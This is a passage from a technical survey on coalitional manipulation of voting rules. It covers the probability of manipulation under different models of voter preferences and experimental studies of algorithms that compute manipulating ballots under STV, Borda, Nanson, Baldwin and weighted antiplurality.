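In a large electorate, three simplifications change the answer by at most a constant. First, the organiser can assume that each ranking has enough voters, since each has about n/m! and the coalition needs only about √n. Second, no other candidate is easier to elect than the runner-up. The eight-voter Borda election described earlier is too small for this to hold, because it has no voters who could help the runner-up. Third, the best voters to recruit are those who rank b immediately above a.

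Let zᵢ be the number of recruits who rank b in place i and a in place i + 1. Each of them can raise b's score by 1 − wᵢ and lower a's by wᵢ₊₁. The program minimises z₁ + … + zₘ₋₁ subject to

Σ (1 − wᵢ + wᵢ₊₁) zᵢ ≥ S_a − S_b,

Σ (1 − wᵢ) zᵢ ≥ n·w̄ − S_b.

The first constraint lets b catch a, and the second lets b reach the average score, n·w̄. A winner can't score below the average, and once b reaches it, the recruits can arrange the rest of their ballots so that no third candidate overtakes b. A coalition that ignores third candidates can end up with a worse result. Pritchard and Slinko describe a six-voter Borda election in which b leads a by half a point. If both abc voters bury b by voting acb, they elect c, their last choice.

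With three candidates, the recruits rank bac or cba, and the program is easy to solve:

- Under plurality, only cba voters can help, and each closes the gap by one point, so the smallest coalition equals the margin.
- Under Borda with weights 1, ½ and 0, either kind of voter closes the gap by half a point, so the smallest coalition is twice the margin.
- Under antiplurality, only bac voters can help, and they can't raise b's score. The second constraint therefore requires b to be above average already, which gives the limit of one half.

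For the general result, Pritchard and Wilson use the dual program, which has the same optimal value but only two variables, λ and μ. It maximises

(S_a − n·w̄)λ + (n·w̄ − S_b)μ

subject to 0 ≤ λ ≤ μ and wᵢ₊₁λ + (1 − wᵢ)μ ≤ 1 for every i from 1 to m − 1. These constraints depend only on the voting rule. The election enters through the distances of the top two scores from the average, and under impartial culture both are of order √n. The smallest coalition is therefore also of order √n, and dividing its size by √n gives a quantity whose distribution settles down as n grows.

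Pritchard and Slinko's constants give the following averages. In k-approval, each voter gives one point to each of their top k candidates.

| Average smallest coalition, 10,000 voters, impartial culture | m = 3 | m = 4 | m = 5 | m = 6 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 49 | 37 | 30 | 26 | 17 |
| Borda | 85 | 47 | 35 | 29 | 20 |
| k-approval, k = m/2 rounded down | 49 | 42 | 37 | 34 | 28 |

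With three or four candidates, Borda is the scoring rule that best resists very small coalitions. With five or more, the rule in which each voter approves half the candidates resists them best, and it beats Borda at every coalition size. Plurality is never the best choice, since antiplurality is at least as resistant at every coalition size for any number of candidates.

No scoring rule resists manipulation better than antiplurality at every coalition size, because only antiplurality can withstand a coalition of unlimited size. With three candidates, coalitions of up to 2√n voters can manipulate nearly all plurality and Borda elections but only about half of antiplurality elections. Against coalitions smaller than √n/4, however, antiplurality is no better than plurality, and Borda is better than both. By six candidates, antiplurality's advantage over plurality has almost disappeared.

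Pritchard and Slinko meant to rank rules by the average size of the smallest coalition, but found that this average favours rules close to antiplurality. Under weights 10, 9 and 0, each cba voter raises b's score by only a tenth of a first place. If b is below average, the coalition may need ten voters for every first place that b is short. The average grows without limit as the middle weight approaches the top one, even though the rule remains easy to manipulate whenever b is above average. Small electorates may not contain such large coalitions. With 32 voters, Reyhani and colleagues find that some coalition can manipulate this rule in only 63% of elections, although the share approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

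### The √n threshold and what it assumes

The √n threshold can hold even when some rankings are more likely than others. In 2007 Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein proved a version for scoring rules, assuming that the sincere voters cast their ballots independently. In 2008 Lirong Xia and Vincent Conitzer extended it to generalised scoring rules, a much wider class that includes Hare's procedure and Copeland's rule. They assumed that the sincere voters draw their ballots independently from the same distribution. Under a generalised scoring rule, the winner depends only on the signs of a fixed list of weighted sums of the ballot counts.

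Both results concern the chosen-candidate question, in which a given group of k manipulators wants to elect a particular candidate. Random variation in the independent ballots moves the gap between two candidates' scores by about √n, while the group can move it by an amount proportional to k. So if k grows more slowly than √n, the group's chance of affecting the result approaches zero.

A coalition whose size grows faster than √n but more slowly than n can almost always elect any candidate tied for the lead in expected score, by ranking that candidate first and spreading the others evenly over the lower places. It can almost never elect a candidate whose expected score trails by a fixed share of the electorate, because that gap grows in proportion to n. The √n threshold therefore applies only to candidates whose expected scores are close.

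*The Impact of a Coalition* (Xia, 2023) drops the assumption that all voters share one distribution. In its semi-random model, an imaginary adversary assigns each voter a distribution from a permitted set to make manipulation as likely as possible. The voters then draw their ballots independently. For many common rules and many permitted sets, the highest probability that k or fewer of the n voters can manipulate is of the same order as the smaller of k/√n and 1.

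Impartial culture is the special case in which the set contains only the uniform distribution, so the result also applies to it. For Hare's procedure and scoring rules with whole-number weights, earlier proofs had shown only that the probability that a single voter can manipulate is between the orders 1/n⁶⁷ and 1/√n. Xia shows that it is of order 1/√n, and that each extra manipulator, up to about √n of them, adds a similar amount.

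Xia also considers coalitions with a harder goal, electing the candidate with the lowest score. Under every scoring rule with whole-number weights except antiplurality, the probability of success is of order (k/√n)^(m − 1), because the coalition must lift its candidate past all m − 1 others. With four candidates, doubling the size of a small coalition makes success about eight times as likely.

The semi-random results describe the worst distributions in the permitted set. If every permitted distribution has a clear leader, the probability of successful manipulation can stay exponentially small until the coalition contains a fixed share of the electorate. Even a single manipulator's chance of success does not go to zero as n grows if the adversary may also alter a fixed share of the ballots after the draw.

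### Why copying raises the threshold to order n

Urn ballots are not independent, but, as explained earlier, they are equivalent to independent draws from a randomly chosen culture. A coalition of k voters, with k below √n, can manipulate only if two conditions hold. First, the culture must be balanced enough that its expected margin is at most about √n votes, which has probability of order 1/√n if the density of the margin is finite at zero. Second, the drawn votes must then produce an actual margin of order k, which has probability of order k/√n. The probability that both hold is therefore of order k/n, the same order as Slinko's upper bound for IAC.

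In a three-candidate plurality election with 10,000 voters, a coalition of at most 100 can manipulate the result about 89% of the time under impartial culture but about 3% of the time under IAC. Clear winners are common under IAC, so a coalition's chance of manipulating the result falls toward zero as the electorate grows, unless the coalition remains a fixed share of the voters.

Under IAC, even a coalition of unlimited size often cannot manipulate the election. For three candidates, Slinko quotes limiting probabilities of manipulation of 7/24 (29%) for plurality, 3/16 (19%) for Copeland and about one half for Borda. Dominique Lepelley calculated these limits exactly with Boniface Mbih and, later, with Pierre Favardin and Jérôme Serais. Favardin and Lepelley studied the subject further in *Some Further Results on the Manipulability of Social Choice Rules* (2006). Reyhani and colleagues computed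 exact values for a small electorate.

| Three candidates, 32 voters | Some coalition can manipulate, IC | Some coalition can manipulate, IAC | Average smallest coalition when one exists, IC | Average smallest coalition when one exists, IAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | 24.7% | 9.0% | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| Antiplurality | 45.0% | 49.9% | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Plurality | 76.8% | 29.5% | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| Borda | 86.6% | 47.5% | 3.9 | 5.0 |

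Antiplurality is the safest of the three scoring rules in the table under impartial culture and the least safe under IAC. Borda is manipulable more often than plurality under both models but needs larger coalitions, so which of the two is preferable depends on the measure. Reyhani and colleagues ranked seven rules under both models by the probability of manipulation, the average size of the smallest coalition, and the average number of interviews an organiser needs, and all six rankings were different.

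The low figures for Copeland's rule depend heavily on how ties are treated. With three candidates and an odd number of voters, the rule either elects a Condorcet winner or produces a three-way tie. Reyhani and colleagues break ties at random and count a manipulation only if it raises the voter's expected utility for every utility scale consistent with the voter's ranking. By that standard, no coalition can manipulate Copeland's rule in these elections. The 19% limit that Slinko quotes was calculated with alphabetical tie-breaking.

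### Why homogeneity affects rules differently

Lepelley and Valognes compared how vulnerable eight rules for three candidates were to manipulation by coalitions, using the Pólya–Eggenberger urn to vary how similar the voters were. The ranking of the rules can depend crucially on that similarity, but Hare's procedure was the least vulnerable at every level.

Homogeneity usually protects an election by giving one candidate a large lead, but how large the lead must be depends on the rule. In the earlier election, 60 voters rank abc and 40 rank cba. Under plurality, Hare's procedure or any rule that always elects the Condorcet winner, a's majority is safe because the 60 voters already have the result they want and the other 40 are too few to change it. Under Borda with weights 2, 1 and 0, a wins by 120 points to 100 for b. If the 40 cba voters vote bca instead, b rises to 140 and wins.

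Under Borda with three candidates, a candidate ranked first by more than two thirds of the voters wins however the others vote. If a share p of the voters rank a first, a gets an average of at least 2p points per voter. Another candidate b can get at most p + 2(1 − p), which is less than 2p when p is above 2/3.

Under antiplurality, no bloc of voters is large enough to guarantee that an election can't be manipulated. If 98 voters rank abc and two rank bca, a scores 98, b scores 100 and c scores 2, so b wins even though 98 voters prefer a. Three of the 98 can make a win by ranking b last, which lowers b's score to 97.

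The probability of meeting these thresholds follows from the urn's limiting shares. With three candidates, the first-place shares follow a Dirichlet distribution whose three parameters are each 2/a, where a is the number of extra copies added after each draw. For antiplurality under IAC, let x be the share of voters who rank the winner last and y the share who rank the runner-up last. A coalition can elect the runner-up if y is at most 1/3 and enough voters rank the runner-up first and the winner second to cover the difference y − x. Integrating over the shares gives a probability of 14/27, or about 52%. The same method gives about 50% at b = 1.

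| Three candidates, very large electorate | IC | IAC | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some candidate has over half the first places | 0% | 56% | 93% |
| Some candidate has over two thirds | 0% | 14% | 66% |
| Some coalition can manipulate plurality | 100% | 29% | at most 7% |
| Some coalition can manipulate Borda | 100% | about 50% | at most 34% |
| Some coalition can manipulate antiplurality | 50% | 52% | about 50% |

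Strong copying nearly eliminates manipulation under plurality but doesn't change how often coalitions can manipulate under antiplurality. As a result, antiplurality resists large coalitions better than plurality does under impartial culture, but worse at b = 1.

Under Hare's procedure, an even smaller lead prevents manipulation. Durand defines a super Condorcet winner as a candidate who has more than an equal share of first places in every subset of candidates that includes them. With three candidates, this means more than a third of all first places and a majority against each rival. Suppose a is such a candidate and a coalition wants to elect b. The voters who rank a first are not in the coalition, so a still has more than a third of the first places and cannot come last in the opening round. Candidate a also cannot lose a final against b, because most voters prefer a to b and none of them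 are in the coalition. The coalition therefore fails. With more candidates, the same argument applies at every round.

### How strong a favourite must be

Durand studies this protection with any number of candidates using the Perturbed Culture, a model that Oliver Williamson and Thomas Sargent introduced in 1967. Each voter independently adopts one fixed reference ranking with probability θ, and otherwise draws a ranking uniformly at random. The model is the same as impartial culture when θ = 0. Unlike the urn, it favours the same ranking in every election.

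The threshold for plurality takes two lines to derive. In a large electorate, the top candidate in the reference ranking has a first-place share of θ + (1 − θ)/m. A share of (1 − θ)/2 prefers any given rival, and all of these voters can vote for that rival. The coalition wins if (1 − θ)/2 is larger than θ + (1 − θ)/m, which simplifies to

θ < (m − 2)/(3m − 2).

As n grows, the probability that some coalition can manipulate approaches one below this value and approaches zero exponentially fast above it. For Hare's procedure the threshold is zero. Among any k remaining candidates, the favourite has a share of θ + (1 − θ)/k, which is more than 1/k for every positive θ, so the favourite is a super Condorcet winner.

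Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, extends the calculation to all the standard rules based on rankings.

| Value of θ above which manipulation vanishes | m = 3 | m = 5 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hare | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plurality with a run-off between the top two | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Nanson | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Copeland | depends on ties | 0.25 | 0.25 |
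| Plurality | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Borda | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Antiplurality | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Borda quickly becomes more vulnerable to manipulation as candidates are added. With ten candidates, nearly three quarters of voters must adopt the reference ranking to prevent the rest from overturning the result. Antiplurality is never safe while θ is below one, because the reference ranking puts only one candidate last. All the other candidates, including the favourite, receive equal numbers of last places on average, so the contest among them remains as close as under impartial culture.

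Durand does not present the Perturbed Culture as realistic, and expects the Mallows model to suit antiplurality and similar rules better. Even so, for most rules, the order of the thresholds matches the order of the manipulation rates in two collections of recorded preferences. The Perturbed Culture gives all-or-nothing probabilities because θ is fixed. In an urn model, the leading candidate's strength varies between elections, so under the same rule some very large elections are manipulable and others are not.

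## Experiments on computing a manipulation

A coalition large enough to change a result must still compute which ballots to cast. The NP-hardness results for STV and Borda's rule cover only the elections where this is hardest. Between 2009 and 2012, Toby Walsh and several co-authors generated large numbers of random elections to find out how hard it is in typical ones. Most of their experiments used the same two generators, impartial culture and an urn with b = 1, so they also show how much an algorithm's performance depends on the generator.

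### One manipulator under single transferable vote

Walsh gave one manipulator full knowledge of n other ballots, picked a candidate at random, and asked whether the manipulator could make that candidate win. Each data point was an average over 1,000 elections, and the numbers of candidates and voters were powers of two up to 128. Walsh was mainly interested in how much work it takes to find a winning ballot or prove that none exists, rather than in how often a voter could gain by lying. In large elections, most of this work goes into proving that no winning ballot exists, because one ballot can seldom elect a candidate picked at random.

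Walsh's program does not try all m! ballots. It follows the count and considers the manipulator's vote only when that vote could change who goes out:

1. Find the candidate with the fewest first places, say x.
2. If x would go out even with the manipulator's vote, eliminate x and continue.
3. Otherwise, try both options. The manipulator can let x go and keep the vote free, or vote for x, so that the next-weakest candidate goes out instead. In the second case the vote stays with x until x is eliminated.
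4. Abandon a branch as soon as the chosen candidate is eliminated, and stop the whole search once a branch elects that candidate.

The first three steps come from an earlier algorithm by Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang and account for the worst-case bound of 1.62^m. Let T(m) be the largest possible number of branches when m candidates remain and the vote is free. If x is eliminated, m − 1 candidates remain and the vote is still free. If x is saved, another candidate is eliminated and the vote is committed to x until x is eliminated too, so at most m − 2 candidates remain when the vote is free again. The worst case is therefore T(m) = T(m − 1) + T(m − 2). This is the Fibonacci rule, so each term is eventually about 1.618 times the one before.

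Walsh added the fourth step. In impartial-culture elections with 128 candidates and 128 voters, it cut the average search from 8.4 million tree nodes to 159,000, and the average running time from nearly two hours to three minutes.

Walsh fitted a curve proportional to d^m to the average number of nodes, where m is the number of candidates. The base d was 1.008 under impartial culture and 1.001 in the urn model. Over 128 candidates, these bases would multiply the number of nodes by 2.8 and 1.1, whereas a base of 1.62 would multiply it by more than 10²⁶. *Manipulability of Single Transferable Vote* (Walsh, 2009), an earlier version of the study, reports that no election took more than a few minutes.

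The two bases are less exact than they look. In Walsh's figures for impartial culture, the average search grows from 963 nodes with 64 candidates and 64 voters to 159,221 nodes with 128 of each, a factor of 165. A base of 1.008 would give a factor of only 1.7. Doubling the number of voters may account for part of the difference, but the fitted curve clearly does not describe the largest elections. In the journal version, *Where Are the Hard Manipulation Problems?* (Walsh 2011), the plots also cover different ranges, up to 128 voters for impartial culture but only 64 for the urn. If the fits used the plotted data, only the impartial-culture fit included the largest electorates.

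Still, the search seems to have been easier in the urn elections. Walsh does not explain why, but a likely reason is that few candidates in them have any first places. This is an inference from the model, and Walsh did not test it. At b = 1, when there are many candidates, 64 voters cast fewer than five different ballots on average, so with 64 candidates about 60 have no first places. If the manipulator saves one of these 60, that candidate has one vote and the others have none. The manipulator's vote then stays with that candidate while the others are eliminated, which takes up most of the count and leaves the search few chances to branch again. Under impartial culture, about 41 of the 64 candidates have at least one first place, and most of those have only one or two, so a single vote can affect many eliminations.

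Two of Walsh's other observations fit this explanation. In the urn elections, the curves of search effort for 4 to 64 voters nearly coincided. Going from 4 voters to 64 raises the average number of different ballots only from about two to about five, so the search should hardly change. Walsh also got almost the same results with single-peaked votes. Two voters with many candidates to rank rarely cast the same single-peaked ballot, so repeated ballots cannot be the whole explanation, but first places are also concentrated in single-peaked votes. When all single-peaked rankings are equally likely, the middle 16 of 64 candidates get about 96% of the first places.

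Elections sampled from two sets of recorded votes were also easy to solve. Walsh's only experiment on coalitions used impartial culture. All coalition members cast the same ballot, and there were as many candidates as other voters. A coalition of about √n members could elect a randomly chosen candidate roughly half the time. The longest searches involved smaller coalitions with little chance of success, not those near the size at which success becomes likely. The same experiment with the urn model would have to test much larger coalitions, since typical margins under that model are of order n.

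### Filling in Borda ballots

Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Study of Borda Manipulation*, compared three fast methods for finding a small coalition that can make a chosen candidate win under Borda's rule, along with the ballots it should cast. None of the three always finds the smallest coalition. A fast method that always does is unlikely to exist, because Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues (2011), in *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation*, proved that the problem is NP-hard for two manipulators.

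Zuckerman, Procaccia and Rosenschein devised REVERSE, the oldest of the three methods. It adds one ballot at a time, with the chosen candidate first and the others in reverse order of their current scores, until the chosen candidate wins. The three researchers proved that it uses at most one more manipulator than necessary.

The two newer methods fix the size of the coalition in advance and assign points instead of writing ballots. Suppose there are four candidates and k manipulators want d to win. They all put d first, which gives d 3k points. They must divide k scores of 2, k scores of 1 and k scores of 0 among the three rivals, with k scores for each rival. Davies and colleagues proved that any such division can be turned into k valid ballots. They showed that one can always pick one score from each rival so that the three scores differ. Those scores make up one ballot, and repeating the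 step produces the rest.

- LSLG, short for "largest score in largest gap", hands out the scores from highest to lowest. Each one goes to the rival with the lowest current total who still has scores to come.
- LSLA also counts how many scores each rival still has to receive. It divides the points a rival can take without overtaking d by the number of scores that rival is still due. The rival with the highest average gets the largest remaining score that fits.

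The 2011 paper renamed LSLG as LARGEST FIT and LSLA as AVERAGE FIT. It gives an example in which the order of the steps matters. Two voters have ranked the candidates cabd and bcad, so a has 3 points, b has 4, c has 5 and d has none. One manipulator cannot make d win, because d would have only 3 points.

REVERSE first adds the ballot dabc, which leaves a, b and c tied at 5 points and d at 3. The next ballot ranks d first and can rank a, b and c in any order. Whichever of them is second gets 2 points and rises to 7, while d reaches only 6, so REVERSE needs a third manipulator.

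LSLG succeeds with two manipulators. Candidate d will have 6 points, and the scores to hand out are 2, 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0. The first 2 raises a to 5, and the second raises b to 6. Candidates a and c, now both at 5, get a 1 each, and the zeros go to b and c. All four candidates finish with 6, so d wins if ties are broken in the manipulators' favour. The ballots are dbac and dacb. LSLA divides the scores in the same way.

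For each generator, Davies and colleagues drew 1,000 elections for every combination of candidate and voter numbers, each chosen from 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128, and counted only distinct elections. When the three methods and some simple bounds did not determine the size of the smallest coalition, they ran an exact solver for up to an hour. This left 177 impartial-culture elections and one urn election unresolved.

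| Elections in which the method found a smallest coalition | REVERSE | LSLG | LSLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial culture, all sizes | 75% | 83% | 99% |
| Urn with b = 1, all sizes | 76% | 42% | 99.7% |
| Impartial culture, 4 candidates | 94% | 93% | 100% |
| Urn with b = 1, 4 candidates | 93% | 66% | 100% |
| Impartial culture, 128 candidates | 66% | 80% | 98% |
| Urn with b = 1, 128 candidates | 64% | 31% | 99.9% |

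LSLG did better than REVERSE under impartial culture but worse under the urn, so a researcher who had used only one generator would have reached a conclusion that depended on which one it was. LSLA came first under both. REVERSE never found a smaller coalition than LSLA, and LSLG did so in only 12 of about 64,000 elections.

These percentages count every failure equally, whether a method used one manipulator too many or twenty. REVERSE uses at most one too many, which hardly matters in a coalition of eighty, but LSLG has no such limit.

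### Why identical votes defeat LSLG

Suppose four voters all rank abcd and a coalition wants to elect d. The candidates start with 12, 8, 4 and 0 points. Three manipulators could raise d only to 9, so at least four are needed. Four are enough if they all vote dcba, which gives c all the 2s, b all the 1s and a all the 0s, and leaves every candidate on 12. No other division of the points works, because a, b and c can take only 12 more points in total without overtaking d, and the four manipulators must give them exactly 12. REVERSE finds these ballots.

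LSLG starts well by giving c two 2s, which brings c level with b on 8. c has two scores still to come and b has four, but LSLG considers only their totals, so it gives each of them one of the two remaining 2s and both rise to 10. Next, c gets a 1, which completes its four scores with a total of 11, and b gets two 1s and rises to 12. The last 1 must go to a or b, and either would then have 13 points, more than d's 12. LSLG therefore needs a fifth manipulator.

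LSLA avoids the mistake because it considers how many scores each candidate has yet to receive. At the start, c can take 8 points in four scores, an average of 2, while the average is 1 for b and 0 for a. Each candidate receives scores equal to its average, and the four resulting ballots are correct.

The error grows with the electorate. Davies and colleagues proved that with 2k identical votes of this kind, where k is a multiple of 36, the smallest coalition has 2k members but LSLG needs at least 2k + k/9 − 3. With 720 identical votes, LSLG needs at least 757 manipulators instead of 720.

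Urn elections at b = 1 often look like this, because a dominant bloc spaces the candidates' scores almost evenly along its own ranking. Under impartial culture the scores lie close to the average, and chance determines which rival is furthest behind. Davies and colleagues attribute LSLG's poor results to identical votes, and the four-voter example shows that identical votes can cause such results. But they did not vary the number of identical votes, so they could not show how much of the fall from 83% to 42% is due to them.

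LSLA's success rate is likewise known only for elections from these two generators, since Davies and colleagues proved no limit on how badly it can fail. Keller and Hassidim (2017), in *New Approximations for Coalitional Manipulation in General Scoring Rules*, give a randomised method with a guarantee that holds for every election. If k manipulators could make their candidate win by a margin of order k√(m log m) points, the method will very probably find ballots that make the candidate win, though perhaps by a smaller margin.

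### Nanson's and Baldwin's rules

Nanson's rule and Baldwin's rule, the latter of which Ivanov calls the inverse Borda rule, both eliminate candidates by their Borda scores. In *Manipulation of Nanson's and Baldwin's Rules*, Narodytska, Walsh and Xia (2011) proved that both rules are NP-hard to manipulate even for one voter, and then tested the three Borda methods on them. They added two methods based on the order of elimination. ELIMINATE puts the chosen candidate first and the others in reverse order of elimination, so the first candidate eliminated is ranked last. REVELIMINATE also puts the chosen candidate first but keeps the others in order of elimination, so the first candidate eliminated is ranked second.

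For elections with five candidates and five voters, they could find the smallest coalition by brute force. They generated 3,000 elections and discarded the 20% or so that the chosen candidate had already won. The table gives the percentage of the remaining elections in which each method found a smallest coalition.

| Method | Borda, IC | Borda, urn | Baldwin, IC | Baldwin, urn | Nanson, IC | Nanson, urn |
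|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVERSE | 95.7 | 96.1 | 74.4 | 75.1 | 74.6 | 78.1 |
| LARGEST FIT (LSLG) | 98.8 | 92.7 | 74.4 | 75.4 | 76.0 | 79.0 |
| AVERAGE FIT (LSLA) | 99.8 | 99.9 | 75.8 | 77.3 | 78.0 | 79.8 |
| ELIMINATE | 95.7 | 96.1 | 62.2 | 68.9 | 65.4 | 72.2 |
| REVELIMINATE | 10.7 | 4.4 | 75.2 | 83.4 | 66.9 | 79.4 |

With samples of this size, each percentage has a standard error of about one point, so many of the differences could be due to chance. The gains for REVELIMINATE are too large to be due to chance. Under Baldwin's rule, it is level with AVERAGE FIT on impartial culture and six points ahead on the urn model. Under Nanson's rule, it moves from fourth place on impartial culture to nearly tied for first on the urn model.

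The size of the elections also matters. Under Borda's rule, the urn lowers the success rate of LARGEST FIT by only six points here, compared with 41 points in the larger elections of the 2010 study. REVELIMINATE's lead under Baldwin's rule also disappears as elections grow. In a second experiment, with 4 to 128 candidates and as many voters as candidates, Narodytska and colleagues compared the average size of the coalitions that the methods found. In the urn, REVELIMINATE found the smallest coalitions with up to 16 candidates. With 128, it needed 91.8 manipulators on average, while REVERSE needed 82.2 and LARGEST FIT 81.8.

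The generator had a much larger effect on the size of the coalitions than the choice of method did.

| Average coalition found by REVERSE | 32 candidates, 32 voters | 128 candidates, 128 voters |
|---|---|---|
| Baldwin, impartial culture | 5.9 | 12.1 |
| Baldwin, urn with b = 1 | 21.7 | 82.2 |
| Nanson, impartial culture | 5.8 | 12.1 |
| Nanson, urn with b = 1 | 22.4 | 87.2 |

When the electorate quadruples, the coalition roughly doubles under impartial culture and almost quadruples under the urn model. This is consistent with margins of order √n and order n, respectively, although the number of candidates quadrupled too.

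*Combining Voting Rules Together* (Narodytska, Walsh and Xia, 2012) found the same pattern with the number of candidates fixed. It studied a run-off between the plurality winner and the Borda winner, using 200 elections for each size. With four candidates and 32 voters, the smallest coalition that could elect the chosen candidate had 2.9 members on average under impartial culture and 11.7 under the urn model. The paper also compared three fast methods, and this time their order did not depend on the generator. The method designed for the combined rule was best or tied for best at every size under both generators, and the one designed for plurality was always worst.

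The lower success rates support only the claim that methods designed for Borda's rule often fail to find the smallest coalition that can manipulate the election under Nanson's and Baldwin's rules. Narodytska and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that these two rules are difficult to manipulate in practice. They also constructed elections with seven candidates and 42n voters in which REVERSE uses at least n more manipulators than necessary under Baldwin's rule, so the error can be large. But under impartial culture, a simple method found about 12 manipulators who could control an election with 128 other voters.

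### Weighted vetoes and "hung" elections

The hardest problems in this series of experiments came from antiplurality, one of the simplest voting rules, in which each ballot is in effect a veto. Walsh (2009), in *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?*, studied this rule with three candidates and voters of different weights, like shareholders with different numbers of shares. A coalition with unweighted votes only has to count how many vetoes each rival needs to lose, but weights make the problem NP-hard even for three candidates.

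Suppose the other voters have cast vetoes of total weight A, B and C against candidates a, b and c, and a coalition of total weight W wants c to win. Its members should never veto c, so they only have to decide how to split their weights between a and b. If ties go to the coalition, the weight S that they put on a must satisfy

C − A ≤ S ≤ W − (C − B).

The problem is then to decide whether some subset of the members has a total weight in this range. Such a subset is usually easy to find when the range is wide, and manipulation is impossible when the upper limit is below the lower one.

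Walsh first let the other voters veto candidates at random, with random weights, and tested 10,000 elections per data point. The chance that k manipulators could elect their candidate was close to 1 − (2/3)e^(−k/√n), which is one third when k is zero and about 75% when k is √n. The search needed only one branch in almost every election, even for coalitions of about √n members. Walsh argues heuristically that once a coalition is large enough to affect the result, the totals A, B and C usually differ so much that the answer is obvious.

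To find harder cases, Walsh constructed "hung" elections, in which all the other voters veto c and the coalition has exactly twice their total weight. Then A = B = 0 and W = 2C, so both limits equal C and the coalition must split its weight exactly in half. Suppose the other vetoes weigh 10 and the four manipulators have weights 1, 5, 6 and 8. These add up to 20, but no subset adds up to 10, so the manipulation fails. Four members are easy to check, but each extra member doubles the number of subsets. Walsh found that the amount of search rose steeply when the largest possible weight was about 2^k, roughly the point where exact halves stop being common.

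One more voter can remove the difficulty. If a voter of weight 1 vetoes a, the coalition needs to put only 9 or 10 of its veto weight on a, and the members with weights 1 and 8 can do that while the other two veto b. If the extra voter vetoes c instead, a and b each need 11, and the coalition's total of 20 is clearly too small. In Walsh's experiment, a single random veto made hung elections easy to solve when its weight was similar to the manipulators' weights.

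Walsh describes the votes in hung elections as highly correlated, but more copying in an urn would not by itself make manipulation harder to compute. The difficulty comes from a coalition's weight being exactly twice everyone else's. Strong copying sometimes produces elections in which everyone ranks the same candidate last, but it does not create that balance of weights. In Walsh's 2011 summary of both studies, the only hard cases are elections with hundreds of candidates and elections that are very tightly hung.

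### What a single value of b cannot show

Using two generators was good practice by the standards of the field. In *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice*, Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2024) surveyed papers from three artificial intelligence conferences and found 130 with experiments on ranked ballots. About 16% of these relied on impartial culture alone, and the guide recommends using several sources of data. The second generator was clearly worth adding to the Borda experiments, because LSLG fell below REVERSE on its elections. Most of the elections were still easy, since LSLA found a smallest coalition in at least 98% of elections at every size under both generators.

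All these urn experiments added m! copies after each draw, so together with impartial culture they cover only b = 0 and b = 1. LSLG must fall behind REVERSE somewhere between the two, perhaps at b = 0.05, where a large bloc is rare, or perhaps only once one bloc usually dominates. Antiplurality's Condorcet efficiency fell and then partly recovered as b rose, so LSLG's decline may not be steady either.

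Durand's analysis of the Perturbed Culture shows that an experiment at two settings can miss a threshold between them. Under Borda's rule, manipulation vanishes when θ exceeds (m − 2)/(m + 1), which is 0.5 with five candidates. Simulations at θ = 0 and θ = 0.9 would show that similar votes prevent manipulation, but not that the change is abrupt or that it happens at θ = 0.5.

Davies and colleagues wrote in 2010 that it would be interesting to try other amounts of copying, but the 2011 and 2012 studies kept the same setting. Running the Borda methods again at b = 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5 would show at which b LSLG drops below REVERSE, and whether that value is the same for four candidates as for 128.

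## Duplicate elections in small random samples

In their Borda experiments, Davies and colleagues drew 36,000 elections from each generator, 1,000 for each combination of six candidate counts and six voter counts. Only 32,679 of the impartial-culture elections and 31,530 of the urn elections were distinct. They excluded the repeats from the published results.

| Elections covered, out of 6,000 drawn | m = 4 | m = 8 | m = 16 | m = 32 | m = 64 | m = 128 |
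|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial culture | 2,771 | 5,893 | 5,966 | 5,968 | 5,962 | 5,942 |
| Urn with b = 1 | 3,929 | 5,501 | 5,502 | 5,532 | 5,494 | 5,571 |

The 178 elections that the exact solver left unresolved are only a small share of those missing. The rest are repeats, which the 2010 paper attributes to small numbers of candidates. That is right for impartial culture, where almost all the repeats have four candidates. But under the urn model, more than half of the repeats have eight or more candidates, and repeats are nearly as common with 128 candidates as with eight.

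Neither the paper nor the 2011 version by Davies and colleagues, which repeats the totals, defines a duplicate. The 2011 version also describes the election sizes only briefly. The compilers of a database linked to the guide by Boehmer and colleagues explain in the entry for Davies and colleagues that they therefore had to infer the sizes from the figure 32,679.

### Four meanings of "the same election"

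The number of duplicates in a sample depends on which differences between elections a researcher ignores. With four candidates and four voters, the possibilities are as follows.

| Two elections are the same if they have | Different elections possible |
|---|---|
| The same profile | 331,776 |
| The same voting situation | 17,550 |
| The same voting situation after renaming the candidates | 762 |
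| The same Borda scores, listed from highest to lowest | At most 76 |

If all four voters switch from abcd to dcba, the profile and the voting situation both change, but renaming the candidates turns one election into the other. The figure of 762 comes from a formula for counting such classes of elections, which Eğecioğlu and Giritligil derive in *The Impartial, Anonymous, and Neutral Culture Model*.

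Two elections can have the same Borda scores without being copies of each other in any of these senses. If two voters rank abc and two rank cba, each candidate gets 4 points. Each candidate also gets 4 points if the four voters rank abc, cba, bac and cab, but no renaming turns two pairs of identical ballots into four different ones. This difference hardly matters under Borda's rule, because a coalition needs to know only the scores and which candidate it wants to elect.

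The limit of 76 comes from the points available. Four voters ranking four candidates give 24 points in total. No candidate can get more than 12, and no two can get more than 20 between them. Only 76 descending lists of four whole numbers meet these conditions.

### Which meaning fits the counts

The published totals let us infer, but not prove, how Davies and colleagues identified repeated elections. A sample of 1,000 elections contains 499,500 pairs. With four candidates and four voters, two impartial-culture elections have the same profile with probability 1/331,776, so we should expect about 1.5 matching pairs. With eight or more voters, we should expect none. If the exact solver finished all the four-candidate elections, as seems likely, 3,229 of them were discarded as repeats. In that case, Davies and colleagues must have used a much broader definition of a repeat than identical profiles.

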